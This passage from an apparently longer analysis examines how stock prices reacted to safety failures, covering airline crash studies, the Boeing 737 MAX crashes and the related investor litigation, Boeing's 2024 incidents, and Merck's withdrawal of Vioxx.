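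Michael Maloney, who later co-wrote the Challenger study, and Mark Mitchell studied how blame affected airline share prices in *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989). They divided 56 fatal crashes between 1964 and 1987 into 34 caused by pilot error and 22 in which the airline was not at fault. After pilot-error crashes, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.6% in one day and 2.3% in two, a loss of $22 million to $31 million in 1990 dollars. Higher insurance premiums accounted for a third to a half of that loss. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that the market did not penalise airlines for crashes that were not their fault.

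Their evidence for the second half of that conclusion is thin. An early version of the study, which the Cato Institute's *The Flight from Equity* described in 1987, found no reaction to crashes without pilot error. In the published version, the estimated loss after such crashes was about half as large as the loss after pilot error. Rose notes that a statistical test could not rule out that both groups had the same average. This is unsurprising with so few crashes. If an airline's shares normally move 2.5% a day, the difference between the two averages has an uncertainty of about one percentage point, only slightly less than the estimated difference itself.

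Mitchell and Maloney also classified crashes by the official finding, which investors did not yet have when they reacted. They assumed that the cause was usually apparent within days, but Alcaide, Celani and colleagues (2022), in *Mathematical Modeling of the Financial Impact of Air Crashes on Airlines*, point out that the NTSB takes months or years to publish a finding. Until then, investors have to estimate how likely it is that the airline was to blame. Suppose that the whole fall in share price reflects blame, that investors' estimates are right on average, and that shares fall twice as far after pilot-error crashes as after others. Investors would then have put the chance of pilot error at about 76% in the crashes where it was the cause, and 38% in the rest. They would have been fairly good at identifying the cause, but the shares of many blameless airlines would still have fallen for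 a while.

### Blame and the manufacturer

Findings on aircraft makers are more contradictory. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) estimated that a manufacturer lost an average of $21.3 million after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. Don Chance and Stephen Ferris, also writing in 1987, found no effect on manufacturers. Alcaide and colleagues also found none in their more recent paper, as did Havelaar's 2018 bachelor's thesis, *The Effect of Aviation Disasters on the Stock Market*, which covered crashes with at least 50 deaths.

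| Study | Period | Crashes | Did it separate crashes by cause? | Average effect on manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalk | 1966–81 | 76 | Yes, 19 blamed on the aircraft | −3.8% over five days in those 19 |
| Chance and Ferris | 1962–85 | 46 | No | None found |
| Havelaar | 2001–18 | 67 | Yes, by technical failure | None found, even after technical failure |
| Alcaide and colleagues | 2001–15 | 8 | No, by whether anyone died | No negative returns |

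Chance and Ferris's result is compatible with Chalk's. Only a quarter of the crashes in Chalk's sample were the manufacturer's fault, and those lowered the manufacturer's shares by an average of 0.97% on the first day. If the other three quarters had no effect, the average across all crashes would be a fall of about 0.24%, which is too small to distinguish from noise in a sample of 46.

Chalk's result is weaker because his 19 crashes include Chicago. Rose suspected that this crash strongly affected the average, and she pointed out that his data showed no significant losses for Boeing or Lockheed. Chicago does not explain the whole loss, because even if it contributed a fall of 10%, the other 18 crashes averaged a fall of about 3.5%. It affects the average more over longer windows. The average loss grew to 4.84% after eight days. Counted in trading days, that period should include the grounding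 of the DC-10, which alone would explain about half of the increase since the fifth day. Investors may also have been gradually learning the cause.

The study by Alcaide and colleagues is too small to contradict Chalk, with only six observations of manufacturers, three of them from accidents in which nobody died. Havelaar's study is a more serious challenge. If technical failure caused a quarter of his 67 crashes, he had about 17 to work with and would very probably have detected a loss as large as the 2.8% that Chalk found over three days, since it would have been more than three times the noise. But his category of technical failure is broad and may include faults caused by an airline's maintenance.

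Manufacturers have also grown much larger. Chalk's averages imply a company worth roughly $560 million, whereas Boeing was worth about $50 billion in 2010. Even if inflation had quadrupled the $21.3 million loss, it would have been less than 0.2% of Boeing's value, far too little for any of these studies to detect. Havelaar's result is thus evidence against losses of several per cent, but it does not show whether faulty aircraft still cost their makers as much money as before. Rose adds that a missing reaction may be rational, because investors know that some aircraft will crash and may learn little about the safety of a design from one more accident.

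Early suspicion of a manufacturer seems to predict the fall in its share price better than whether it is eventually found responsible. Krieger and Chen, whose work Alcaide and colleagues review, found that manufacturers' shares fell significantly only when the media blamed them, often on ambiguous evidence. *The Influence of Aviation Disasters on Engine Manufacturers* (Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, 2021) reports that engine makers' shares fell by an average of 1.64% in one day, whether or not their engines were responsible. That figure is suspiciously large, because General Electric was worth more than $200 billion for much of the 2000s, and a 1.64% fall would have cost its shareholders over $3 billion, far more than one crash would normally cost an engine maker.

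A single crash can still move a large manufacturer's shares if investors already distrust it. After an Air India Boeing 787 crashed in June 2025, Boeing's shares fell about 5% on the first reports, before anyone had established the cause. Rogelberg (2025) noted in *Boeing stock sinks after fatal crash of Air India Dreamliner* that whistleblowers had previously warned the FAA about the same model.

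## The Boeing 737 MAX flight-control software

Investors' distrust of Boeing dates largely from two crashes of the 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led the flight-control software to push the nose down. The flaw became public soon after the first crash, so for four months investors could trade on a known danger while the MAX was still flying. Boeing's share-price movements after the public warnings are easy to check, unlike those in the DC-10 case.

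### How one sensor could push the nose down

*In re The Boeing Company Aircraft Securities Litigation* (2022), an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, describes how the MAX was designed. It draws partly on investors' allegations and partly on facts from Boeing's settlement with prosecutors. Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with the Airbus A320neo. It put larger engines on an existing design so that pilots of older 737s could switch to the MAX with a few hours of computer training. Tests in 2012 showed that the engines tended to tip the nose up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to correct this.

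MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When this angle became so steep that the wing could stall, MCAS swivelled the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

The aircraft had two sensors measuring this angle, but MCAS used only one of them. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. The pilots could raise the nose with switches on their controls, but MCAS activated again because the sensor was still sending the false reading. Pulling back on the control column did not turn MCAS off. On the Lion Air flight, it activated more than 20 times before the crew lost control.

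The flight manual did not mention MCAS. In 2015 Boeing told the FAA group that sets pilot training that MCAS would work only at high speed, in a manoeuvre that airline pilots hardly ever fly. Boeing later extended MCAS to nearly the whole speed range without telling the group. If the FAA had required simulator training, Boeing would have owed its customers $280 million in rebates.

In November 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, wrote to a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022. Most MAX aircraft had no working alert to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, although the manual said they had one.

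### The warnings and the share price

The table sets the main warning signs beside Boeing's closing share price.

| Date | Event | Public or private at the time | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | A test pilot and an engineer see that a faulty sensor could trigger MCAS | Private | About $130 |
| November 2016 | Forkner's messages about the simulator | Private | About $150 |
| October 26, 2018 | Last close before the Lion Air crash | – | $359.27 |
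| October 29, 2018 | Lion Air crash | Public | $335.59 |
| November 6–7, 2018 | Boeing's bulletin to pilots and the FAA's emergency directive | Public | About $370 |
| November 13, 2018 | Press reports that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS | Public | About $350 |
| December 2018 | FAA estimates about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life without a fix | Private until December 2019 | $322.50 at month-end |
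| February 2019 | Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, learns of Forkner's messages | Private | $439.96 at month-end |
| March 8, 2019 | Last close before the Ethiopian crash | – | $422.54 |
| March 11, 2019 | First trading day after the crash | Public | $400.01 |
| March 12, 2019 | The European Union and India ground the MAX | Public | $375.41 |
| March 13, 2019 | The FAA grounds the MAX | Public | $377.14 |
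| March 29, 2019 | End of the quarter | – | $381.42 |
| October 18, 2019 | The press publishes Forkner's messages | Public | $344.00 |

The most alarming information was private, so Boeing's stock price could have reflected it only if insiders traded. Investors had the FAA's November 7 directive, which warned of an unsafe condition likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. Within a week, they also knew that the software was new and that pilots had not heard of it.

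Boeing's shares nevertheless rose 18% between the last close before the first crash and the last close before the second, while the S&P 500 rose 3%. In January 2019 Boeing reported annual revenue above $100 billion for the first time, and the shares jumped. Random daily moves of 1.5% typically produce a swing of 14% over about 90 trading days, roughly the size of the rise relative to the market. The rise therefore shows that investors were not very worried, but it could easily have hidden a discount of a few per cent for the MCAS risk.

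### The reaction to the two crashes

Fitzmaurice and McSorley, in *Volatility Analysis of Boeing and the 737 Max Crashes*, estimated Boeing's beta at 1.13 from monthly returns between 2010 and 2019. Applying that figure to daily returns gives a rough event study:

| Trading day | Boeing | S&P 500 | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2018 (Lion Air crash) | −6.6% | −0.7% | −5.8% |
| November 13, 2018 (MCAS in the press) | −2.1% | −0.1% | −1.9% |
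| March 11, 2019 (after the Ethiopian crash) | −5.3% | +1.5% | −7.0% |
| March 12, 2019 (EU grounding) | −6.1% | +0.3% | −6.5% |
| March 13, 2019 (FAA grounding) | +0.5% | +0.7% | −0.3% |

Given daily noise of 1.5%, the falls on October 29 and in March were far too large to be chance. The fall on November 13, when investors learned the most about the design flaw, was small enough to be ordinary daily movement.

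The fall in Boeing's stock on October 29 is hard to attribute to the Lion Air crash alone. That afternoon, the press reported that the US government was preparing tariffs on all remaining Chinese imports, which would have threatened one of Boeing's largest markets. The stock also recovered most of the loss within two days. Fitzmaurice and McSorley suggest that the crash's location limited the reaction, because earlier research had found that US investors react less to crashes outside the United States and Europe. Lion Air also had a poor safety reputation, and the European Union had banned it until 2016.

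The reaction to the second crash was larger and lasted longer. Katz, Jasper and Johnsson (2019), in *Boeing Stock Tumbles 11% in Biggest Two-Day Drop in a Decade*, put the two-day loss at almost $27 billion. The market rose on both days, so the loss relative to the market was larger, with a cumulative abnormal return of about −13.5%, or $32 billion. Fitzmaurice and McSorley describe a quick rebound after this crash too, but by the end of March the shares had regained only $6 of the $47 they had lost.

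The timing suggests that investors were reacting to the groundings as well as to the crash. There was no new crash on the second day, but Europe grounded the MAX despite the FAA's assurances, and the shares fell about as much as they had on the first. When the FAA grounded the MAX, the price barely moved, presumably because investors had already expected it. The DC-10's grounding in 1979 likewise cost shareholders about as much as the crash that preceded it.

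### Airbus and the airlines

The evidence on other companies is weaker. *The 2018/19 Boeing 737 Max crashes* (Witting, 2020), an event study of Boeing, Airbus and several airlines, found negative stock price reactions among manufacturers and among airlines. But Boeing and Airbus were the only manufacturers in the study, so Boeing's fall alone could explain the manufacturers' result. The finding does not show that Airbus's shares fell.

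*Guilt through association* (Cioroianu, Corbet and Larkin, 2021) estimated how the daily returns of 19 airlines changed in the 20 days after each crash, allowing for movements in the Dow Jones index and in aviation shares generally. Eight of the airlines flew only Boeing aircraft. Returns were significantly lower at three of these eight after the Lion Air crash, and at five after the Ethiopian crash, including Southwest, Ryanair and TUI. Among the 11 airlines with mixed fleets, only Icelandair had a significant loss after the Ethiopian crash, and China Eastern had a gain. Investors therefore seem to have worried about airlines' dependence on the aircraft mainly after the second crash.

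The sizes of these effects are not credible. The estimated loss for Southwest is 2% a day, which would have cut the company's value by a third over 20 days. Its shares did not fall nearly that much. The contrast between all-Boeing and mixed fleets is plausible, since a grounding hurts an airline more if it has no other aircraft to use, but the study's estimates are not a reliable measure of shareholders' losses.

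### The first reaction and the later bill

The US grounding of the MAX lasted 20 months, and that delay accounts for most of what the accidents cost Boeing. Analysts at Canaccord Genuity had thought the plane could fly again in six to eight weeks. Soon after the second crash, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a forecast, which Fitzmaurice and McSorley cite, that the accidents would cost Boeing less than $5 billion.

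| Cost to Boeing | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to airlines, as estimated in January 2020 | $8.3 billion |
| Higher cost of building the aircraft, same estimate | $6.3 billion |
| Cost of halting and restarting production, same estimate | $4.0 billion |
| Criminal penalty and fund for victims' families, 2021 | $0.7 billion |
| Securities and Exchange Commission penalty, 2022 | $0.2 billion |
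| Further settlement with the Justice Department, 2025 | $1.1 billion |
| Total | $20.6 billion |

Press reports usually put the 2021 settlement with the Justice Department at $2.5 billion. Nearly $1.8 billion of that was compensation to airlines, which Boeing had already included in the amount in the first row.

The table leaves out private settlements with victims' families, most of which are confidential. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports one award from August 2026. An award of $29 million for each of the 346 deaths would total about $10 billion, but many families settled years earlier and insurers paid part of the cost. Some customers are also still suing Boeing. Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case* describes a suit by subsidiaries of the airline Norwegian, which say Boeing misled them into buying the aircraft.

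Lost orders are harder to value. Global Finance's *Boeing Crashes Its Growth Model* reports that Garuda Indonesia cancelled 49 aircraft, worth around $5 billion, little more than a week after the second crash. That sum is revenue, not profit, and few other airlines cancelled at first. Airbus had a long backlog, so an airline that switched would have waited at least three years for its aircraft. In June 2019, with the MAX still grounded, the owner of British Airways agreed to order 200 MAX aircraft at a discount.

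By the end of March 2019, Boeing had lost $23 billion in market value since the crash, or about $32 billion relative to the market. This loss already exceeded the eventual $20.6 billion bill and was several times the published forecast. By this measure investors anticipated the bill well, although the comparison counts the entire loss, part of which reflected lost orders and damage to Boeing's reputation.

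Boeing's later share price suggests that investors initially underestimated the damage. The shares ended 2019 at $325.76, which left the company's market value $55 billion below its level before the Ethiopian crash, even though the S&P 500 had risen 18%. About 40% of that loss had occurred by the end of March, or about 30% after allowing for the market's rise. The later decline may not all be due to the MAX, because random variation in the share price over nine months is more than 20% and Boeing had other problems in 2019, such as delays to its 777X airliner. Still, much of the decline came as Boeing kept postponing the MAX's return.

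Any comparison of Boeing's share price that runs past February 2020 mostly measures the effect of the pandemic, which stopped most air travel and pushed the shares below $100. Airlines cancelled hundreds of MAX orders that year, but the cancellations can't be cleanly separated into those caused by the grounding and those caused by the pandemic. The grounding had delayed deliveries long enough that many customers were entitled to cancel when the pandemic gave them a reason to.

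### Underreaction or a reasonable bet on a quick fix

Between the two crashes, investors knew the flaw existed. They had to estimate the probability, p, that it would cause a second crash before Boeing fixed it, and the loss, L, that would follow. If they had thought a second crash unlikely, the fall in Boeing's stock price in March suggests that L was about $33 billion.

Two ways of estimating the probability of a second crash from the evidence give very different answers. The FAA's private figure of about 15 crashes covered a future fleet of some 4,800 aircraft. If each flew for 30 years, that would be one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. The MAX fleet was still small and flew only about 115 aircraft-years between the two crashes, which implies a probability of about 1% for a crash in that period.

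The fleet's own record was much worse than that. Boeing had delivered 74 MAXs in 2017 and would deliver 256 more in 2018, so the fleet had flown for about 150 aircraft-years when the Lion Air plane crashed. At that rate, the chance of another crash in the next 115 aircraft-years was slightly more than even. This estimate rests on a single crash and assumes that telling pilots about MCAS did not reduce the risk.

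The formula for warnings turns these probabilities into the fall that each would have justified in a company worth about $200 billion, starting from a probability of almost zero:

| View of the risk | Probability of a second disaster before the fix | Justified fall in value |
|---|---|---|
| FAA's private estimate | 1% | $0.3 billion (0.2%) |
| A moderately worried investor | 10% | $3.3 billion (1.7%) |
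| The fleet's own record | 50% | $16.5 billion (8%) |

Taken literally, the fall on the day of the Lion Air crash implies that investors put the probability at about 35%, and they changed their minds within days. The smaller fall on November 13 implies that the probability rose by about 12 percentage points, but that fall could just as well have been noise.

If investors underreacted, they assumed a probability near the top of the table when the right one was near the bottom. They had some reason to know better, because a single faulty sensor had brought down a nearly new aircraft, all other MAX aircraft had the same part, and Boeing had still not delivered the promised software four months later.

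One argument that investors reasonably bet on a quick fix is that pilots could handle the fault in the meantime. Boeing and the FAA both told crews to follow an existing checklist, which had them switch off the stabiliser's motor. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely. An earlier model of the 737 had also crashed twice in the 1990s because of a flaw in its rudder, but it was never grounded and went on to be one of Boeing's most successful aircraft. Airlines, which knew far more about aircraft than most investors, kept buying. The list of orders in Cioroianu and colleagues' paper includes 40 aircraft for the Korean airline Jeju Air, dated November 19, 2018, less than a week after the press disclosed MCAS.

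The expectation of a quick fix looks like the better explanation for November 2018. Even an investor who had seen the FAA's estimate could have justified only a tiny fall in the price from it. The mistake was Boeing's assumption, which the FAA accepted, that pilots would recognise the fault and respond within seconds. Investors had little independent evidence about how pilots would respond, but Boeing's internal safety board found that the Lion Air pilots had not quite responded as the design assumed.

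Optimism is harder to defend after the second crash, because Ethiopian Airlines had given its pilots additional training after the Lion Air accident and one of its planes crashed anyway. Analysts still expected a fix within weeks. They misjudged L more than p, and that error may have cost investors more than anything they missed in November.

### What Boeing told the market

Boeing's public statements after the Lion Air crash led to a regulatory action and several lawsuits. In September 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, accused Boeing and Muilenburg of misleading investors. In a November 2018 press release, Boeing had called the MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", although an internal review had already identified a safety problem with MCAS. In April 2019, after the second crash, Muilenburg said publicly that there had been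 no gaps in the aircraft's certification, although he already knew about Forkner's messages. Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg paid $1 million to settle the SEC's case, without admitting or denying its findings.

Investors who sue for fraud must show that executives knew their statements were false or recklessly ignored the risk, which the SEC did not have to prove. A month before the SEC settlement, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the claims about Boeing's statements in November and December 2018. It agreed that referring pilots to existing procedures had been misleading, but found that the investors had not adequately alleged that Muilenburg knew this. It also considered general assurances that the aircraft was safe too vague to matter to investors. Claims about several statements after the Ethiopian crash survived, and in 2024 a second judge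 allowed an amended suit to go ahead.

Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Investors Gain Class Status in 737 MAX Safety Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the judge certified a class of investors who bought Boeing shares between November 7, 2018, and October 18, 2019, the day the press published Forkner's messages. The shares fell 6.8% that day, or about $25 each. The investors had wanted the period to run until December 2019. The judge refused, partly because the market knew by November that the MAX would not return that year and partly because no large falls followed the later statements. ch-aviation's *US court grants investor class action over B737 MAX* says the market knew this from media reports by November 11.

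The investors' expert used an event study to measure how much the alleged deception had inflated the price. Since a false reassurance may leave the price unchanged, the expert has to estimate the inflation from the fall in price when the truth comes out. But the $25 fall reflects how investors reacted to Forkner's messages in October 2019, when the MAX had been out of service for seven months and they feared a longer grounding. The same messages might have moved the price by a different amount in November 2018, when the aircraft was flying and Boeing expected to sell thousands more.

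The claimed damages are also larger than that fall can account for. The law firm Willkie (2026), which filed a brief supporting Boeing's appeal, puts them at more than $15 billion. A $25 fall across all of Boeing's roughly 565 million shares comes to only about $14 billion, and many shareholders had bought before the class period. The claim must therefore rely on other falls as well, probably including those of March 2019, when investors were also reacting to the crash itself.

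In May 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed to review the certification, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Wins Review of Investor Class Status in 737 Max Lawsuit* (2026). The court has not ruled. A separate suit by a group of equity funds is continuing in Illinois. *Boeing Must Face Trimmed 737 Max Securities Fraud Suit* (Chiem, 2026) reports that the funds can pursue claims about certain statements made after the two crashes, but not about an accident in January 2024.

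That accident, in which a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, led to further suits, and Boeing has done better in those. Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026) reports that on July 20 another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, decertified a class of investors. Boeing's lawyers at Gibson Dunn (2026) say the investors hadn't supplied a method for calculating damages across the whole class before the lower court certified it. The Seventh Circuit doesn't have to follow that decision, but Boeing is raising similar objections there. In August a Delaware judge dismissed a suit seeking to hold Boeing's directors and officers responsible for the safety problems behind the blowout, as Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports.

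### Eight incidents in early 2024

Nobody died in the Alaska Airlines blowout, but it was the first of a series of incidents that kept Boeing in the news for months. *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) studied eight events between January and June 2024, seven of them incidents in service and one an NTSB report on the blowout. It compared each share with its national market index, using the 30 trading days before each event to estimate normal returns.

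| Company | From one day before to one day after | From one day before to five days after |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | −3.69% | −6.30% |
| Airbus | +2.11% | +3.86% |
| Embraer | +2.50% | +3.64% |
| 55 airlines | −0.48% (not significant) | −0.80% (not significant) |

The blowout itself had the largest effect. Over the longer window, Boeing's abnormal return was −10.95%, close to its raw two-day fall after the Ethiopian crash, and Airbus's was +8.53%. At market values at the time, Boeing's shareholders lost about $16 billion and Airbus's gained about $10 billion. Investors evidently saw the problem as Boeing's own and expected airlines to buy more from its rivals. Airbus stood to gain from Boeing's trouble, unlike the shuttle contractors after Challenger, who did not stand to gain from another company's trouble.

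The averages are based on fewer independent events than the study counts. Three of the incidents took place on March 7, 8 and 11, so their longer windows cover mostly the same days, and the study counts roughly the same fall of 9% to 10% three times. Treating the three as one event reduces Boeing's average loss from 6.3% to about 5.2%. The same days brought news of a criminal investigation into the blowout and of an FAA audit in which Boeing had failed 33 of 89 checks. Those reports probably mattered more to investors than the March 7 incident, in which a United Airlines 777 more than 20 years old lost a wheel.

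The results for the smaller incidents are doubtful. The study counted a three-day loss of 1.30% in June as statistically significant, which would require the random daily variation in Boeing's returns to be only about 0.4%, far below its usual level. It also found a significant loss in May, around the day a Southwest MAX rolled from side to side in flight, but investors cannot have been reacting to that incident because the public did not hear about it until June. The January and March falls are much too large to dismiss in this way, and they account for most of the average.

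Cró and colleagues also split the airlines by fleet. Those with an above-average share of Boeing aircraft had an abnormal return of −1.47% over three days, while the rest gained 1.15%. Low-cost airlines lost 1.12% on average, although easyJet and Wizz Air, which fly only Airbus aircraft, gained.

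## Vioxx and the withdrawal of dangerous drugs

After the Lion Air crash, investors had to judge the MAX from one accident and a regulator's directive. Investors in drug companies usually have more evidence, because companies test drugs on thousands of patients and the results appear in medical journals that industry analysts read. But the harm is harder to notice than a plane crash, because heart attacks caused by a drug are mixed in with the many that would have happened anyway. Finding the extra ones takes a statistical comparison, and specialists may disagree about what it means.

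The American company Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from May 1999 until September 30, 2004, when it withdrew the drug because of its heart risk. Merck's shares fell 27% that day, although evidence of the danger had been public for more than four years.

### How a painkiller could cause heart attacks

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 is involved in pain and inflammation. COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, so blocking it can cause ulcers and bleeding. Merck designed Vioxx to block only COX-2.

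According to Chesler (2015), in *In re Merck & Co., Inc. Securities, Derivative & "ERISA" Litigation*, a ruling in a suit by Merck's shareholders, suspicion arose from a company trial in 1997. The trial found that Vioxx reduced the body's production of a substance that prevents blood clots, but not of one that promotes them. Garret FitzGerald, the pharmacologist who led the trial, suggested that this imbalance might cause clots in vulnerable patients. A pharmacology journal published his results in the month Vioxx went on sale, and the paper concluded that their implications were unclear. Merck had other evidence that it did not publish. A 1998 company trial recorded more heart and circulation problems on Vioxx than on a placebo, according to Sloviter (2008) in *In Re Merck & Co., Inc*, an appeals court opinion in the same suit.

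Stronger evidence came from VIGOR, a trial that compared Vioxx with naproxen in 8,076 arthritis patients. Merck announced the results on March 27, 2000. Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems, but about 4 in 1,000 patients taking it had heart attacks, against 1 in 1,000 taking naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen prevents heart attacks, as aspirin does, and that Vioxx was harmless. No patients took a placebo, so the results could not show which drug caused the difference.

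The size of the difference was evidence against this "naproxen hypothesis". If Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented about three-quarters of heart attacks. FitzGerald told Merck privately that this effect was twice what he would expect from aspirin, and any specialist could have made a similar comparison from the published figures. But the trial recorded only about 16 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen. With so few heart attacks, the true ratio could have been below two, and an effect like aspirin's might explain a ratio that small.

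### The warnings and Merck's share price

Nobody seems to have published Merck's abnormal return for any warning before the withdrawal. Sloviter's opinion gives the raw price change for some of those warnings.

| Date | Warning sign | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| March 27, 2000 | Merck announces the VIGOR results | No figure |
| August 22, 2001 | The medical journal JAMA publishes an analysis of trials of Vioxx and similar drugs | No figure |
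| September 21, 2001 | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a warning letter to Merck | −6.6% by September 25, regained by October 1 |
| October 9, 2001 | The *New York Times* reports that Vioxx may raise the risk of heart attacks | No significant movement |
| April 2002 | Merck adds the VIGOR heart data to the label | No figure |
| October 22, 2003 | Merck reports flat earnings and falling Vioxx sales | −6.5% |
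| October 30, 2003 | The press reports a study of Medicare patients | No figure for the day |
| August 2004 | An FDA-funded study of patients in California finds a higher risk | No figure |

The clearest test is the FDA's warning letter, which accused Merck of playing down the heart attacks in VIGOR and of promoting the naproxen hypothesis without saying that Vioxx might cause clots. Merck's shares fell $4.16 over three trading days, a loss of about $9 billion in market value, but a week later they were 2.2% above their starting price.

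The raw figures are misleading, however, because the stock market was recovering from its fall after the September 11 attacks. The S&P 500 rose 2.8% while Merck's shares were falling, and was up 5.5% by October 1. Merck's abnormal return was −8% to −9% over the three days and −1% to −3% by October 1, depending on whether its beta was 0.5 or 1. Investors therefore reacted strongly to the letter but reversed most of that reaction within a week. A lasting discount of 3%, worth about $4 billion, could easily have gone undetected.

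The fall in Merck's share price in October 2003 is harder to interpret, because the company also announced 4,400 job cuts that day. But Vioxx sales were falling partly because doctors had responded to the reports about heart attacks, and investors saw the effect in the sales figures.

A gradual loss of confidence would be almost impossible to detect in Merck's share price. The shares traded at $85 in October 2000 and closed at $45.07 on the day before the withdrawal, a fall of 47%, while the S&P 500 fell 18%. The standard errors in *Product Liability Litigation* (Rotthoff 2007), a dissertation on the case, imply daily noise of about 1.8%. Noise of that size adds up to more than 50% over four years. Merck also spun off a large subsidiary in 2003, which lowered the share price independently of Vioxx.

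### Why analysts kept recommending the shares

Analysts knew about the risk. Sloviter's opinion mentions one at ABN Amro who doubted Merck's explanation within weeks of the VIGOR announcement. In February 2001, J.P. Morgan called the naproxen hypothesis "poorly proven" and compared the VIGOR result to early signals about two other drugs that companies later recalled. That August, the JAMA analysis raised a "cautionary flag" and called for a trial of heart risk, but some analysts dismissed it as old news. After the FDA's letter, analysts at seven firms either kept their ratings at "buy" or "hold" or kept forecasting higher revenue from Vioxx.

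An investor who was certain in 2002 that Vioxx caused heart attacks might still have reasonably thought a withdrawal unlikely. Many drugs stay on sale despite dangerous side effects, and shareholders faced a large loss only if Merck had to stop selling Vioxx or pay heavy damages. The FDA let Merck put the heart data under "precautions" on the label, a less serious heading than "warnings". Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said on the day of the withdrawal that the company could probably have kept selling the drug with a new label. In February 2005 a panel of FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 in favour of allowing its sale.

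This defence is weaker for the last year. The study reported in October 2003 used the records of more than 50,000 Medicare patients. It found that heart attack risk in the first 30 days was 39% higher on Vioxx than on Celebrex, a similar drug made by Pfizer, a difference that naproxen could not explain. Merck, which had paid for the study, objected that only a randomised trial could settle the matter, since patients given different drugs might have differed in other ways. It raised the same objection to the California study in August 2004.

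The objection was sound, but Merck had passed up the chance to answer it. In December 2001 it told about 300 analysts that it would run a large trial of heart risk, but it dropped the plan in March 2002 and relied on earlier trials instead. Shareholders later produced evidence that a senior Merck scientist had been warned that some of these were too small to detect the danger. By September 2004, investors had seen several comparisons that suggested Vioxx raised heart risk, and no adequate trial that suggested otherwise. A substantial discount in Merck's share price would have been justified, but the price record cannot show whether there was one.

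### The withdrawal

The evidence finally became clear in another trial, APPROVe, which Merck had designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. About 2,600 patients took either Vioxx or a placebo. Forty-five patients on Vioxx had a serious event such as a heart attack or stroke, compared with 25 on placebo, and the gap appeared only after 18 months of treatment. If the drug had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 60. The ratio was much smaller than in VIGOR, but naproxen could not explain it because the comparison group took a placebo.

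Merck announced the withdrawal before the market opened on September 30. Its shares, which had closed at $45.07 the day before, opened at $33.40 and closed at $33.00, so 97% of the fall had happened by the first trade. CNN/Money's *Merck yanks arthritis drug Vioxx* (2004) put the loss at $25 billion. Rotthoff used the number of shares outstanding to calculate a loss of $26.8 billion. His event study gives an abnormal return of about −24% over three days, with a test statistic of −7.7. He found no significant movement over the following three days.

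Some people knew about the problem before the public did, because the trial's safety board had reviewed the data on September 17 and recommended stopping the trial. Rotthoff found no abnormal movement in Merck's stock price in the days before the announcement and concluded there was no evidence of insider trading. But his test would have missed a small effect from early selling. Noise in the price over the eight trading days after the board met was about 5%, so early selling would have had to move the price by about 10% to stand out.

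Merck's shares kept reacting to news about Vioxx long after the company stopped selling it. The table uses Rotthoff's figures, which are not adjusted for the market.

| Date | News | Merck | Change in Merck's value | Pfizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2004 | Withdrawal | −26.8% | −$26.8 billion | +1.4% |
| November 1, 2004 | The *Wall Street Journal* reports on internal Merck emails | −9.7% | −$6.7 billion | −0.5% |
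| February 18, 2005 | FDA advisers vote on Vioxx and similar drugs | +13.0% | +$8.3 billion | +6.9% |
| August 19, 2005 | Merck loses the first trial over a patient's death | −7.7% | −$5.1 billion | −1.3% |
| November 3, 2005 | Merck wins the second trial | +3.8% | +$2.3 billion | +1.3% |

Pfizer's shares hardly moved after the withdrawal, even though losing Vioxx as a competitor should have helped the company. Investors may have worried that Pfizer's own drug, Celebrex, had the same defect. FDA advisers eased that worry by voting 31 to 1 in favour of Celebrex, and Pfizer gained $13.1 billion in market value, more than Merck did.

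The swings in Merck's stock price after each verdict suggest that investors had little idea what the lawsuits would cost. In the first trial, a Texas jury awarded $253 million to one widow. State law would have cut that to about $26 million, but Merck was expected to face nearly 10,000 such cases.

### Whether the fall was too large

Merck's share price fell 27%, although Vioxx had brought in only 11% of the company's sales in 2003, or $2.5 billion. Rotthoff estimated Merck's lost future profits at $11.5 billion, about 11% of the company's $100 billion value. The rest of the fall mostly reflected expected lawsuits and damage to Merck's reputation. The table adds the known costs of the case.

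| Cost to Merck | Amount |
|---|---|
| Future profits from Vioxx, Rotthoff's estimate | $11.5 billion |
| Recall and unsold stock | $0.7 billion |
| Money set aside for legal defence by December 2006 | $1.6 billion |
| Settlement with patients, 2007 | $4.85 billion |
| Settlement with the US government over marketing, 2011 | $0.95 billion |
| Settlement with shareholders, 2016, including legal fees | $1.06 billion |
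| Total | $20.7 billion |

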